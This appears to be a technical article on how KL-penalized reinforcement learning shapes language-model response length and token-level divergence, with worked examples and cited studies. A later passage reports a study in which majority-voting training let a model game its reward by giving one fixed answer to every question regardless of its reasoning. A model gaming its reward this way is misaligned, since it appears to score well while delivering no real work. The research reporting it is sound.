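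In the two-number task, many MARA runs learned the format and produced 1 and 2 about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests. A separate reward model scored MARA's responses at 1.45 on average, against 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard algorithms, although each figure has a standard error of about 0.1. MARA did better on two measures of diversity and slightly worse on a third. In a drug-design task, it found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules within a fixed budget, compared with 6,569 for the standard method.

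These experiments measured reward and diversity, but the formula also affects length. MARA adds the break-even reward to each good response. Suppose the anchor is a short correct answer. At $\beta=0.05$, a longer correct answer with one extra one-in-a-million token receives an additional 0.69. If the extra text is instead a particular 1,000-token check that lowers the log-probability by 134 nats, the answer receives an additional 6.7. MARA therefore gives more reward to long trajectories whenever they are individually less likely than the anchor, even if the extra tokens don't improve the answer. It does the same for improbable short responses.

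### One answer in many wordings

A specific long text is improbable partly because the model could have written the same thing in many other ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this effect in multiple-choice questions. If "computer" and "PC" are both valid answers, they split the probability of the idea they share, so each looks less likely than that idea.

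The effect grows with length. Suppose the reference model checks its work after half of its answers, always with the same reasoning, but chooses between two equally good synonyms at 20 points in the check. The check then has $2^{20}$ versions, about a million, and the gap between stopping and any single version is 13.9 nats. This is almost the same as the gap for the one-in-a-million token in the earlier example, although here the model checks its work half the time. The pairwise gap can therefore be the same for a step that the reference almost never takes and a common step with many wordings. MARA doesn't distinguish these cases either. If it made each version as probable as stopping, the model would check its work about a million times as often as it stopped.

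Much of the uncertainty in real reasoning seems to be of this harmless kind. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example where the model could write either "company" or "company's", which raises the entropy without changing the argument. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a planning function, such as choosing the next approach. Most of the others were variations in phrasing or calculation. A large part of the 134 nats for a long check may therefore come from its wording rather than the decision to check.

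Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that a model's most probable single text can be very different from what it usually produces. They searched for the most probable output of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on a thousand instructions. For 70.7% of them it was the empty text, in which the model stops at once. This happened more often for prompts that called for longer answers, even though the empty text was no more probable for them, because the probability of a good answer was spread over more versions. Yoshida and colleagues illustrate this with a paper that has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts. If one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten fixed bad outputs, a perfectly trained model gives each bad output a higher probability than any single abstract, yet almost never produces a bad output.

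The probability that a policy takes the longer route is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that take it. One way to group these texts is by method. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) groups trajectories because the same one almost never occurs twice in training. It puts trajectories together when an update that makes one more likely also makes the others more likely, and on a set of mathematics problems these groups largely matched recognizable solution methods. To study how the penalty affects length, it is natural to group trajectories by their number of steps.

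## What happens to the distribution of lengths

Many different texts have the same number of steps. The probability that the optimal policy produces exactly $L$ steps is the sum of its probabilities for all of these texts:

$$\pi^*(L)=\sum_{y:\,|y|=L}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(L)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid L\right]}{Z}$$

The optimal policy produces a trajectory of $L$ steps with probability $\pi^*(L)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(L)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid L]/Z$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(L)$ is the reference model's probability of that length, the expectation is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over trajectories of that length, and $Z$ is the same average over all trajectories. If the average is the same at every length, it equals $Z$ and cancels, so $\pi^*(L)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(L)$. A reward independent of length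 therefore leaves the length distribution unchanged for every positive $\beta$.

This result requires more than equal average rewards. Suppose every short response earns 0.5, while half the long ones earn 0 and the other half earn 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is 2.7 for short responses and 4.2 for long ones, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards. The optimal policy therefore produces long responses more often than the reference does. With a pass-or-fail reward, equal average rewards are enough, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is $1+s(L)\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, where $s(L)$ is the reference model's success rate at length $L$.

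The optimal policy can have the same length distribution as the reference model even though each long text is extremely improbable. Suppose the reference model's reply to a question is one fixed word 10% of the time and a 100-token paragraph 90% of the time. Each token in the paragraph is one of two equally likely options. These options lower the log-probability of any particular paragraph by about 69 nats, so the one-word reply is more than $10^{29}$ times as probable. But there are $2^{100}$ possible paragraphs, and together they have a probability of 0.9. If all replies earn the same reward, the optimal policy also produces a paragraph 90% of the time.

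The divergence penalty shows the same contrast. A policy that always writes a paragraph, but words it as the reference would, makes every paragraph $1/0.9$ times as probable as it is under the reference. Its divergence is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11 nats. A policy that always writes one particular paragraph has a divergence of 69.4 nats, nearly all of which comes from fixing the wording.

### How the mean length changes as the penalty weakens

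When the reward does vary with length, the mean length changes at a rate with a simple formula. Let $\lambda=1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\lambda$ is the optimal policy's mean reward, so the derivative of $\log\pi^*(y)$ is $r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]$. Multiplying by the length and averaging gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[L]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[L\,(r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r])\right]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(L,r)$$

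As the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy's mean trajectory length rises if the covariance between length and reward is positive, meaning that longer trajectories tend to earn more. It falls if the covariance is negative.

Suppose the reference model writes short responses 80% of the time and long ones 20%. Short responses succeed 20% of the time and long ones 60%. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

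| $\beta$ | Share of long responses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (the reference model) | 20% | 28% |
| 1 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 74% |
| Approaching zero | 43% | 100% |

The long share rises to only 43% as $\beta \to 0$, even though long responses succeed three times as often as short ones. Of the reference model's responses, 16% are short and correct and 12% are long and correct. In the limit, the optimal policy produces only these correct responses, so the long share is 12/28. If the two success rates were swapped, the long share would fall to about 11% at $\beta=0.5$ and to 8% in the limit.

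The limit assumes that the policy can produce the correct short responses without the wrong ones. A real network often can't predict which short attempts will succeed. Suppose it could change only how often it writes a long response, with success rates fixed at 20% for short responses and 60% for long ones. The best long share would then be about 36% at $\beta=0.5$, 93% at $\beta=0.1$, and 100% in the limit. On a task where longer responses succeed more often, a trained network's responses could therefore become much longer than those of the unrestricted optimum.

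For pass-or-fail rewards, the mean length changes in the same direction at every $\beta$. The optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct responses and among wrong ones, so the mean length of each group stays fixed. Lowering $\beta$ only increases the share of correct responses, which moves the overall mean steadily from the reference model's mean length toward the mean length of its correct responses.

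With graded rewards, the mean length can rise and then fall as $\beta$ decreases. Suppose a 100-token reply earns 0, a 1,000-token reply earns 0.5, and a 300-token reply earns 1, with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The mean length is 453 tokens under the reference model. It rises to about 770 at $\beta=0.2$, where the 1,000-token reply is the most likely, and falls to about 300 at $\beta=0.05$, where the 300-token reply has almost all the probability.

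### Correctness and length for the same question

Each prompt has its own tilted distribution, so only the variation among responses to the same prompt matters here. Comparisons across questions can mislead, because models write more on harder questions and also fail more often on them. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of length from that of difficulty by sampling 20 responses per question from each of four reasoning models. The models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of questions as on the easiest third. But for a given question, shorter responses were usually more accurate. On competition mathematics, a 49-billion-parameter model's shortest response to each question was correct 63.4% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a random response and 28.9% for the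 longest.

We can use these data to estimate how far the optimal length would move if one of these models were the reference for further training. With a pass-or-fail reward and a very weak KL penalty, the mean length would approach that of the model's correct responses. The table gives both means, in thousands of reasoning tokens. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

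| Model | Mathematics, middle third: all / correct | Mathematics, hardest third: all / correct | GPQA-Diamond, hardest third: all / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 14.6 / 11.4 | 16.6 / 12.4 | 7.0 / 7.1 |
| R1-32B | 13.3 / 10.9 | 15.7 / 14.4 | 7.9 / 8.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 15.6 / 14.8 | 22.3 / 19.1 | 10.6 / 11.1 |
| R1-670B | 15.5 / 15.3 | 28.4 / 23.0 | 17.9 / 17.9 |

On mathematics, the optimal policy's responses would be 1% to 25% shorter than the reference's. On the hardest science questions, they would be the same length or up to 5% longer. The mathematics figures probably overstate the shortening, because each third still mixes questions of different difficulty, and the easier ones contribute more of the correct answers. Responses that hit the token limit don't explain the pattern, since Hassid and colleagues excluded them from this comparison.

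Other measurements mostly agree, though very short responses are often worse too. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) ranked ten responses to each question by length for two small reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy peaked between the shortest and the fourth-shortest response and then declined. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) scaled response lengths separately for each competition problem and found that the accuracy of two newer models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, rose with length to a maximum and then fell. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), keeping only reasoning traces below 12,000 words improved accuracy on competition problems, but a cap of 5,000 words lowered it and a cap of 2,000 lowered it further.

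The relationship also depends on how hard the question is for the model. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a clear peak in accuracy only on questions that Qwen3 models answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. On easier and harder questions, accuracy hardly changed with length. The covariance rule gives a second reason to expect mean length to change little on those questions. For a pass-or-fail reward, the covariance equals $p^*(1-p^*)$ times the difference in mean length between correct and wrong responses, and $p^*(1-p^*)$ is small when nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. On a hard question, this factor can become large once a weaker KL penalty has raised the success rate.

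According to Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, long responses fail more often because an early mistake causes both the extra length and the failure. They sampled 128 responses per problem and found that the longer ones typically contained a serious early mistake. They then cut wrong responses short and had the model continue from the remaining part. In most cases, the first 20% of a wrong response was enough to lower the chance of success considerably.

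Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested more directly whether length itself matters. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25. They then paired responses to the same question that followed the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer response was only half a percentage point less accurate on average. On grade-school mathematics, extra length did help some models without reasoning training, by 7.9 points in one case. Where longer responses did better, the extra text tended to contain checks, and restatement made no difference.

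The covariance rule holds whichever explanation is right. The optimal policy gives less probability to failed responses than the reference model does, so if these are mostly long, its mean length falls even when length did not cause the failures. In that case, a stronger KL penalty makes responses longer on average, contrary to the per-token intuition, because it keeps more of the reference model's long failures in the distribution.

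The pattern may not hold for every reference model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that the longest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's responses to a set of mathematics problems were markedly less accurate, but that the longest tenth of Qwen3-30B-Thinking's were 84.4% correct, a few points below its most accurate tenth by length. These figures pool different problems, which should exaggerate any decline with length, so Qwen3's decline within a single problem should be even smaller. For a model like this, a reward for correctness would change the length distribution very little.

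### Adding a cost for each step

An explicit cost per step changes the length distribution directly. If the reward is $r(y)-cL$, the extra factor is the same for all trajectories of a given length:

$$\pi^*(L)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(L)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid L\right]e^{-cL/\beta}$$

Each additional step multiplies the probability by $e^{-c/\beta}$, however likely that step was under the reference model. The KL penalty contains no such factor. Increasing $c$ always lowers the optimal mean length, because the derivative of the mean length with respect to $c$ is the negative of the length's variance divided by $\beta$.

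Even a small length penalty can make responses much shorter. Suppose the reference model stops after each token with probability 0.001, so its mean length is 1,000 tokens, and success is unrelated to length. A penalty of 0.0001 per token lowers the reward of a 1,000-token response by 0.1. This reduces the mean length to about 334 tokens at $\beta=0.05$ and to about 10 at $\beta=0.001$, where the weaker KL penalty does little to keep the policy near the reference model's lengths.

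*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to correct answers only. It gives each one a length reward of $1-L/C$, where $C$ is the maximum length, and derives the tilted distribution that maximizes this reward under a KL penalty. The method is meant to avoid a problem with subtracting a length penalty from the reward for correctness. In the paper's example, three correct answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens get rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after the length penalty, and three wrong answers get 0. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so it treats the 4,000-token correct answer as worse than average and discourages it.

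Li and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's way of comparing rewards, but the combined reward also contributes. If the six answers are equally likely under the reference model, each starts at 17%. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy for the combined reward lowers the long correct answer to 12% and each wrong answer to 8%. Li and colleagues' method reweights correct answers only relative to each other. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it cut response length on easy mathematics problems by 77% and reduced performance by 1.1%.

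A length penalty can also tilt the distribution without retraining the language model. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to predict how much text remains at each point, using a constant penalty per token with a discount. During generation, they raised the probability of tokens that this network predicted would lead to shorter continuations. On grade-school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model solved about 63% of problems this way with an average of about 200 tokens, compared with about 6% when they used a hard limit to reach the same average length. The model could already write short correct solutions, and the tilt made them more frequent.

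Training may still fail to reach the optimum for its reward. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with a reward for correctness minus $L/L_{\max}$, where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. Responses became shorter at first, but their average length later grew as wrong responses got longer. A length cost can only lower the optimal policy's average length, so this growth must have come from the training process. They suspect that continued pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a valid solution.

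### An entropy bonus without a reference model

Some training methods reward variety with an entropy bonus, $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy. If this bonus replaces the KL penalty, the optimal probability of a trajectory is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\alpha}$. This is the earlier formula with every token sequence weighted equally instead of by its reference probability.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each additional position multiplies the number of possible sequences by 100,000. If rewards are equal, about 99.999% of the probability falls on sequences at the length limit, nearly all of them random strings of tokens. Without a length limit, the objective has no maximum. To offset the growth in the number of sequences, the reward would have to fall by $11.5\alpha$ for every extra token.

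The KL penalty also contains an entropy bonus, but its other term, the reference model's log-probability, offsets the growth in the number of possible sequences. In the paragraph example, there are $2^{100}$ wordings, each with a probability proportional to $2^{-100}$, so the two factors cancel.

Using both a KL penalty and a separate entropy bonus upsets this balance. The optimum is then proportional to

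$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\;e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The exponent on the reference probability is below 1, which narrows the gap in probability between likely and unlikely texts. If $\alpha$ is one-ninth of $\beta$, the exponent is 0.9. The combined weight of the $2^{100}$ wordings then grows by a factor of about a thousand, and the optimal policy writes a paragraph 99.99% of the time instead of 90%, even though the rewards are equal. A modest entropy bonus can therefore lengthen responses considerably when long responses have many possible wordings.

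### A reward that grows with length

If each step earns a reward of $c$ instead of a penalty, each extra step multiplies the probability by $e^{c/\beta}$. The normalizer is finite only if the reference model's length distribution falls off faster than this factor grows. In the earlier example, where the reference model stops after each token with probability 0.01, this requires $c$ to be below about $0.01\beta$.

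The optimal policy's mean length becomes very sensitive to the reward well before that point. The reference model's mean length is 100 tokens, while the optimal policy's is about 200 with $c=0.005\beta$ and about 950 with $c=0.009\beta$.

He and colleagues also trained models with correctness plus $L/L_{\max}$ as the reward. This reward is at most 2, so $Z$ is finite, but the optimal policy still shifts probability toward longer responses. The models wrote longer responses, and late in training the increase coincided with repeated cycles of the same reasoning. The formula may explain the repetition. Once a passage has begun to repeat, each further token is often highly predictable, so repetition adds to the reward with little loss of reference probability.

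### Why the most probable text is often too short

Machine translation researchers met a similar puzzle before language models became widely used. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and the usual goal was to find the most probable one. Programs used beam search, which extends only a few promising partial translations at a time and can miss the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed an exact search and applied it to 2,169 English sentences. The model's most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of them, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens.

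Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation, although it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still only slightly longer than the minimum. They concluded that the models had a serious bias toward short translations.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, objected that the most probable translation is a poor guide to what a model usually produces. They drew random samples from models for six translation directions and found that the samples matched human translations reasonably well in length, while beam search usually produced shorter translations. On text like the training data, only 7% to 29% of sentences, depending on the direction, had at least one empty translation in 1,000 samples. Those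 sentences averaged 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose an empty translation has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the best real translation has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7. The real translation then has a probability of about 0.00002, so the empty one is over 40 times as probable. Yet 999 in 1,000 samples would contain text, because the remaining probability is spread over a huge number of translations. For many sentences, Eikema and Aziz found no repeats among 1,000 samples.

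Some of the probability on empty translations is still a modeling error, since human translators rarely leave a sentence blank. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that the share of sentences with an empty most-probable translation fell sharply when training omitted label smoothing, which moves a little probability to every token, or when it added machine-generated translations. In one setting the share fell almost to zero. Yoshida and colleagues likewise found that empty most-probable outputs were much rarer after instruction training, at 16% and 7.7% for two models built on LLaMA-7B.

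Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty optimizes an average over samples, so the effect of training on length appears in the distribution of sampled lengths, not in the most probable text. With equal rewards, $\pi^*$ and the reference model have the same most probable text, which may be empty even if both usually write long paragraphs. In that case, searching for the most probable text would give an unusually short answer from either model.

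The bias toward short texts returns when a training method uses log-probability as a score. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) note in *REFA* that methods without a reference model often divide the log-probability by length to counter this bias. The self-reward that Tomihari and Sato studied has the same bias. At $\beta=0.5$ it cubes every reference probability, so the $2^{100}$ paragraphs in the earlier example would have a combined weight of about $2^{-200}$, and the optimal policy would almost always give the one-word reply.

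## Where the penalty is paid and when the policy stops

The log-ratio of a sampled response is a sum over its tokens, and some terms can be negative. Averaging over responses gives a sum of nonnegative terms, which show how much each point in a response contributes to the divergence.

### The penalty as a sum over tokens

Take the term for token $t$, hold the text before it fixed, and average over the token itself. The result is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities after that text. Later tokens don't affect the average, because the probabilities of all possible continuations sum to one. Adding up the positions gives the chain rule for the KL divergence:

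$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full proof as part of a study of how vision-language models lose earlier skills. It uses the divergence from the old policy to the new one, so it averages over text from the old policy. The training penalty uses the opposite direction, so the average here is over text from the trained policy, but the proof is the same.

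Each term is zero if the policy and the reference have the same next-token probabilities at that point, and positive otherwise. In the earlier example of a one-word reply or a 100-token paragraph, the policy that always writes a paragraph incurs all of its 0.11 nats at the first token, because it copies the reference after that. If the policy also always uses the same wording, it incurs another 0.69 nats at each of the 100 tokens.

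The average also weights each point by how often the policy reaches it. A divergence of 5 nats after a prefix that occurs in one response out of a thousand adds only 0.005 nats to the total. (Some training losses weight or estimate these terms differently, which changes the accounting.)

### The optimal policy one token at a time

The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the probability of a complete response, but a model generates one token at a time. To find the optimal next-token probabilities, we need a number that summarizes the prospects of a partial response. This is the soft value of a prefix $s$:

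$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid s\right]$$

The average is over the ways in which the reference model might complete $s$. For a complete response, $V$ is the reward, and for an empty one it is $\beta\log Z$. Splitting the average by the next token $a$ gives a recursion:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{V(sa)/\beta}$$

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), which studies text generation guided by scores for partial answers, gives both forms. The recursion starts from the rewards of complete responses and determines the soft value of every shorter prefix.

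The optimal policy's probability of producing a response that begins with $s$ is the sum of the tilted probabilities of all its completions, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,e^{V(s)/\beta}/Z$. Dividing this expression for $sa$ by the same expression for $s$ gives the next-token probability:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{V(sa)-V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy makes a token more likely than the reference does if the token raises the soft value, and less likely if the token lowers it. Where no possible next token changes the soft value, the policy matches the reference. The formula does not depend on how many tokens came before or how many will follow.

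The soft value is the highest expected reward minus remaining penalty that any policy can achieve from $s$ onward. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that it lies between the reference's mean reward and the highest possible reward, approaching the first when the penalty is very strong and the second when it is very weak. Suppose the reference succeeds from some prefix 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its expected reward is 0.01, but at $\beta=0.1$ the soft value is 0.54, because a policy can shift its later tokens toward successful completions while incurring a moderate penalty.

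As Zhang notes, replacing the soft value with the reference's expected reward would give a different policy, because the expected reward does not account for how the policy will act later. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin with token A or token B. Every response that begins with A earns 0.3. Of those that begin with B, 10% earn 1 and the rest earn 0. At $\beta=0.1$, a rule based on expected reward favors A by a factor of about 7. The soft value after B is 0.77, so the optimal policy favors B by a factor of about 110.

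### The decision to stop

The stop token is one of the possible next tokens, and the soft value after it is simply the reward of the response as it stands, $r_{\text{stop}}$. Let $V_{\text{cont}}$ be the soft value of not stopping, which is $\beta$ times the log of the reference's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all longer completions. The odds of continuing are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{continue})}{\pi^*(\text{stop})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{continue})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{stop})}\;\exp\left(\frac{V_{\text{cont}}-r_{\text{stop}}}{\beta}\right)$$

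The optimal policy is more likely than the reference to continue if $V_{\text{cont}}$ is above $r_{\text{stop}}$, and less likely if it is below. If every continuation earns the same reward as stopping, the odds don't change. For example, suppose an agent has already repaired a program and would earn the same reward whether it submitted now or ran twenty more tests first. At each point, it submits with the same probability as the reference.

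When the reward depends on the choice between stopping and checking, the effects on correct and wrong answers are very unequal. Suppose a model has written an answer, and the reference would stop there 90% of the time and check the work 10% of the time. The checks fix 30% of wrong answers and make 5% of correct ones wrong.

| Answer so far | Chance of a check under the reference | Optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | Optimum, $\beta=0.1$ |
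|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10% | 24% | 99.9% |
| Correct | 10% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

When the penalty is weak, the optimal policy almost always checks after a wrong answer, because stopping there earns nothing. After a correct answer, a check can't help and may do harm, but the optimal policy still checks almost as often as the reference model. Even as $\beta$ approaches zero, the odds of a check fall by only 5%, the share of correct answers that checks make wrong.

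The example assumes that the decision to stop can depend on whether the answer is correct. A real network often can't detect this, so correctness is more like a random event outside the policy's control. Random events need a different calculation, which is shown below for tools with unpredictable results.

### A limit on the total divergence

The optimal policy scores at least as well on the objective as the reference model itself, which has no penalty. Its expected reward minus its penalty is therefore at least the reference's expected reward. Rearranging gives

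$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]}{\beta}\;\le\;\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\beta}$$

The total divergence cannot exceed the gain in reward divided by $\beta$, however long the responses are. It falls below this limit by exactly the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Zhang shows that $\beta\log Z$ equals the reference's mean reward plus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Since $\beta\log Z$ is also the optimal policy's score, the two divergences add up to the gain in reward divided by $\beta$. In the example with three responses, where the reward rose from 0.40 to 0.83 at $\beta=0.5$, they add up to 0.86 nats, of which the penalized divergence is 0.39.

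With a pass-or-fail reward, the total divergence is also at most $-\log p$, where $p$ is the reference model's success rate, even if the penalty is very weak. The normalizer $Z$ is at least $p\,e^{1/\beta}$, so a correct response becomes at most $1/p$ times as probable as it was, and its log-ratio is at most $-\log p$. Wrong responses become less probable, so their log-ratios are negative. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the divergence approaches $-\log p$, because the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to its successes.

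If the reference succeeds 1% of the time, the limit is 4.6 nats. This averages 0.046 nats per token for responses of 100 tokens and 0.00046 for responses of 10,000. The table shows the exact divergence for this success rate.

| $\beta$ | Success rate of the optimum | Total divergence (nats) | Limit from the reward range, $1/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 | 10 |
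| 0.001 | Almost 100% | 4.61 | 1,000 |

The token formula also shows which tokens contribute these nats. When the penalty is weak enough, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's probability of each token by approximately the ratio of the reference's chance of success after that token to its chance before it. Suppose the reference picks a useful method once in ten attempts, then completes it correctly once in ten, and never succeeds with any other method. The choice of method contributes 2.3 nats, and the later choices that determine success contribute another 2.3. The rest of the response, possibly thousands of tokens of routine algebra, contributes nothing.

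Length can still matter by lowering the success rate. If a task needs 50 consecutive steps and the reference gets each one right 90% of the time, its success rate is 0.5%, and the limit is 5.3 nats. With 500 such steps, the limit is 53 nats. A reward of 1 at $\beta=0.1$ offsets only 10 nats, so the optimal policy completes the 50-step task about 99% of the time and the 500-step task almost never. These steps add to the divergence because the reference sometimes gets them wrong, and 500 steps that it always got right would add nothing.

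### Drift at every token

A policy that is still in training, or that cannot represent the optimum, may differ slightly from the reference at every token. A small change of style could cause this. So could an update that makes one useful token more likely but also shifts others, because a network uses the same parameters at every position. If the divergence is $d$ nats at every token, the total is $d$ times the average length. Luo and colleagues state this relation for responses of a fixed length.

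A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000. At $\beta=0.05$, this lowers the objective by 0.05 for the short response and by 5 for the long one. With a reward between 0 and 1, the policy that writes the long responses scores worse than the reference even if it always succeeds. To match the reference, it would have to keep its drift below 0.002 nats per token. At $\beta=0.001$, the limit would be 0.1 nats per token.

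Such a policy can improve its score by stopping sooner. Suppose its drift is fixed and only its stopping decisions can change. Each extra token then lowers the score by $\beta d$, as a length penalty of that size would. The factor $e^{-c/\beta}$ for a length penalty of $c$ per token therefore becomes $e^{-d}$, and $\beta$ cancels out. In the earlier example, where the reference stops after each token with probability 0.001 and writes 1,000 tokens on average, a drift of 0.01 nats per token lowers the optimal mean length to 91 tokens for any positive $\beta$.

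Every extra step therefore does incur a penalty for a policy with unavoidable drift. If training can remove the drift instead, the policy gains more that way, and its best mean length returns to 1,000 tokens.

The effect of drift on behavior can also grow with response length. Luo and colleagues prove that if two policies differ by a drift of $d$ nats per token, their expected rewards on responses of $H$ tokens differ by at most $\sqrt{Hd/2}$ times the range of the reward. For a reward between 0 and 1 and a drift of 0.0001 nats per token, the bound is 0.07 at 100 tokens and 0.71 at 10,000.

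An optimal policy can still diverge in proportion to length if the reward is summed over tokens, because the reward's range then also grows with length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, analyze this case and allow a divergence of $\delta$ nats per token. Far from the end of a long response, the optimal policy adjusts the next-token probabilities in nearly the same way at every step. They also show that, as responses get longer, the optimal policy becomes close per token to the simpler procedure of generating $e^{m\delta}$ responses of $m$ tokens and keeping the best. With $\delta=0.01$, that means about 3 samples for 100 tokens and about $10^{43}$ for 10,000. The range of a terminal reward can instead be fixed, in which case the optimal policy does not reach a divergence limit that keeps increasing with length.

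### Changes concentrated in a few tokens

A policy that changes only a few tokens avoids the penalty on the others. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Don't Peek at the Answer* to explain a failure in training without an answer key. In such training, the model answers each question several times, and a response earns a reward if its final answer matches the most common one. A policy can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, regardless of its reasoning.

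Their lemma on answer-only collapse compares two ways to make answers agree. Making the whole response constant incurs a penalty at every token of the reasoning, while making only the answer constant incurs one at just the few answer tokens. Since the reward depends only on agreement between answers, the second change earns the same reward with a smaller penalty. In their experiments, training with majority voting improved accuracy at first, but accuracy then dropped sharply as the answers became less varied, until the model gave the same final answer to different questions.

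The lemma correctly explains why the penalty discourages fixing every token in a chain of reasoning, but it counts tokens without measuring how improbable they are. Suppose the reference's reasoning leads to a particular answer 30% of the time. The reference writes that answer with probability 0.999 after such reasoning and 0.001 after any other reasoning. A policy that leaves the reasoning unchanged but always writes this answer has a divergence of about 4.8 nats, because the answer usually contradicts the reasoning before it. A policy that makes the matching reasoning more common has a divergence of only 1.2 nats. The second policy is optimal if the penalty is weak and only this answer earns the reward. It can vary its wording freely and needs to change only the choices that determine where the reasoning leads.

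The KL penalty alone therefore doesn't explain why the model abandoned its reasoning. Ye and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that probably matters more. Majority voting rewards the most common answer, and shared parameters then make that answer more likely for every question. Their method blocks updates through the answer tokens, so only the reasoning can change, and refines the voting reward. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best majority-voting checkpoint and 43.9% for training on the correct answers.

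The KL penalty can also favor spreading a change over many tokens. When many tokens each affect the reward a little, adjusting all of them slightly adds up to less divergence than adjusting one of them a lot, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. An explicit length penalty spreads the change in this way. In the earlier example, with a length penalty of 0.0001 per token and $\beta=0.05$, the probability of stopping rises from 0.001 to 0.003 at every token, and the total divergence is only 0.43 nats.

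When the reward is for correct answers, measurements on real models do find changes concentrated at a minority of token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning at every token of the trained models' responses to competition mathematics problems. The paper measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the KL divergence but is symmetric and has a maximum of about 0.69 nats. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO and at more than 98% after training with SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

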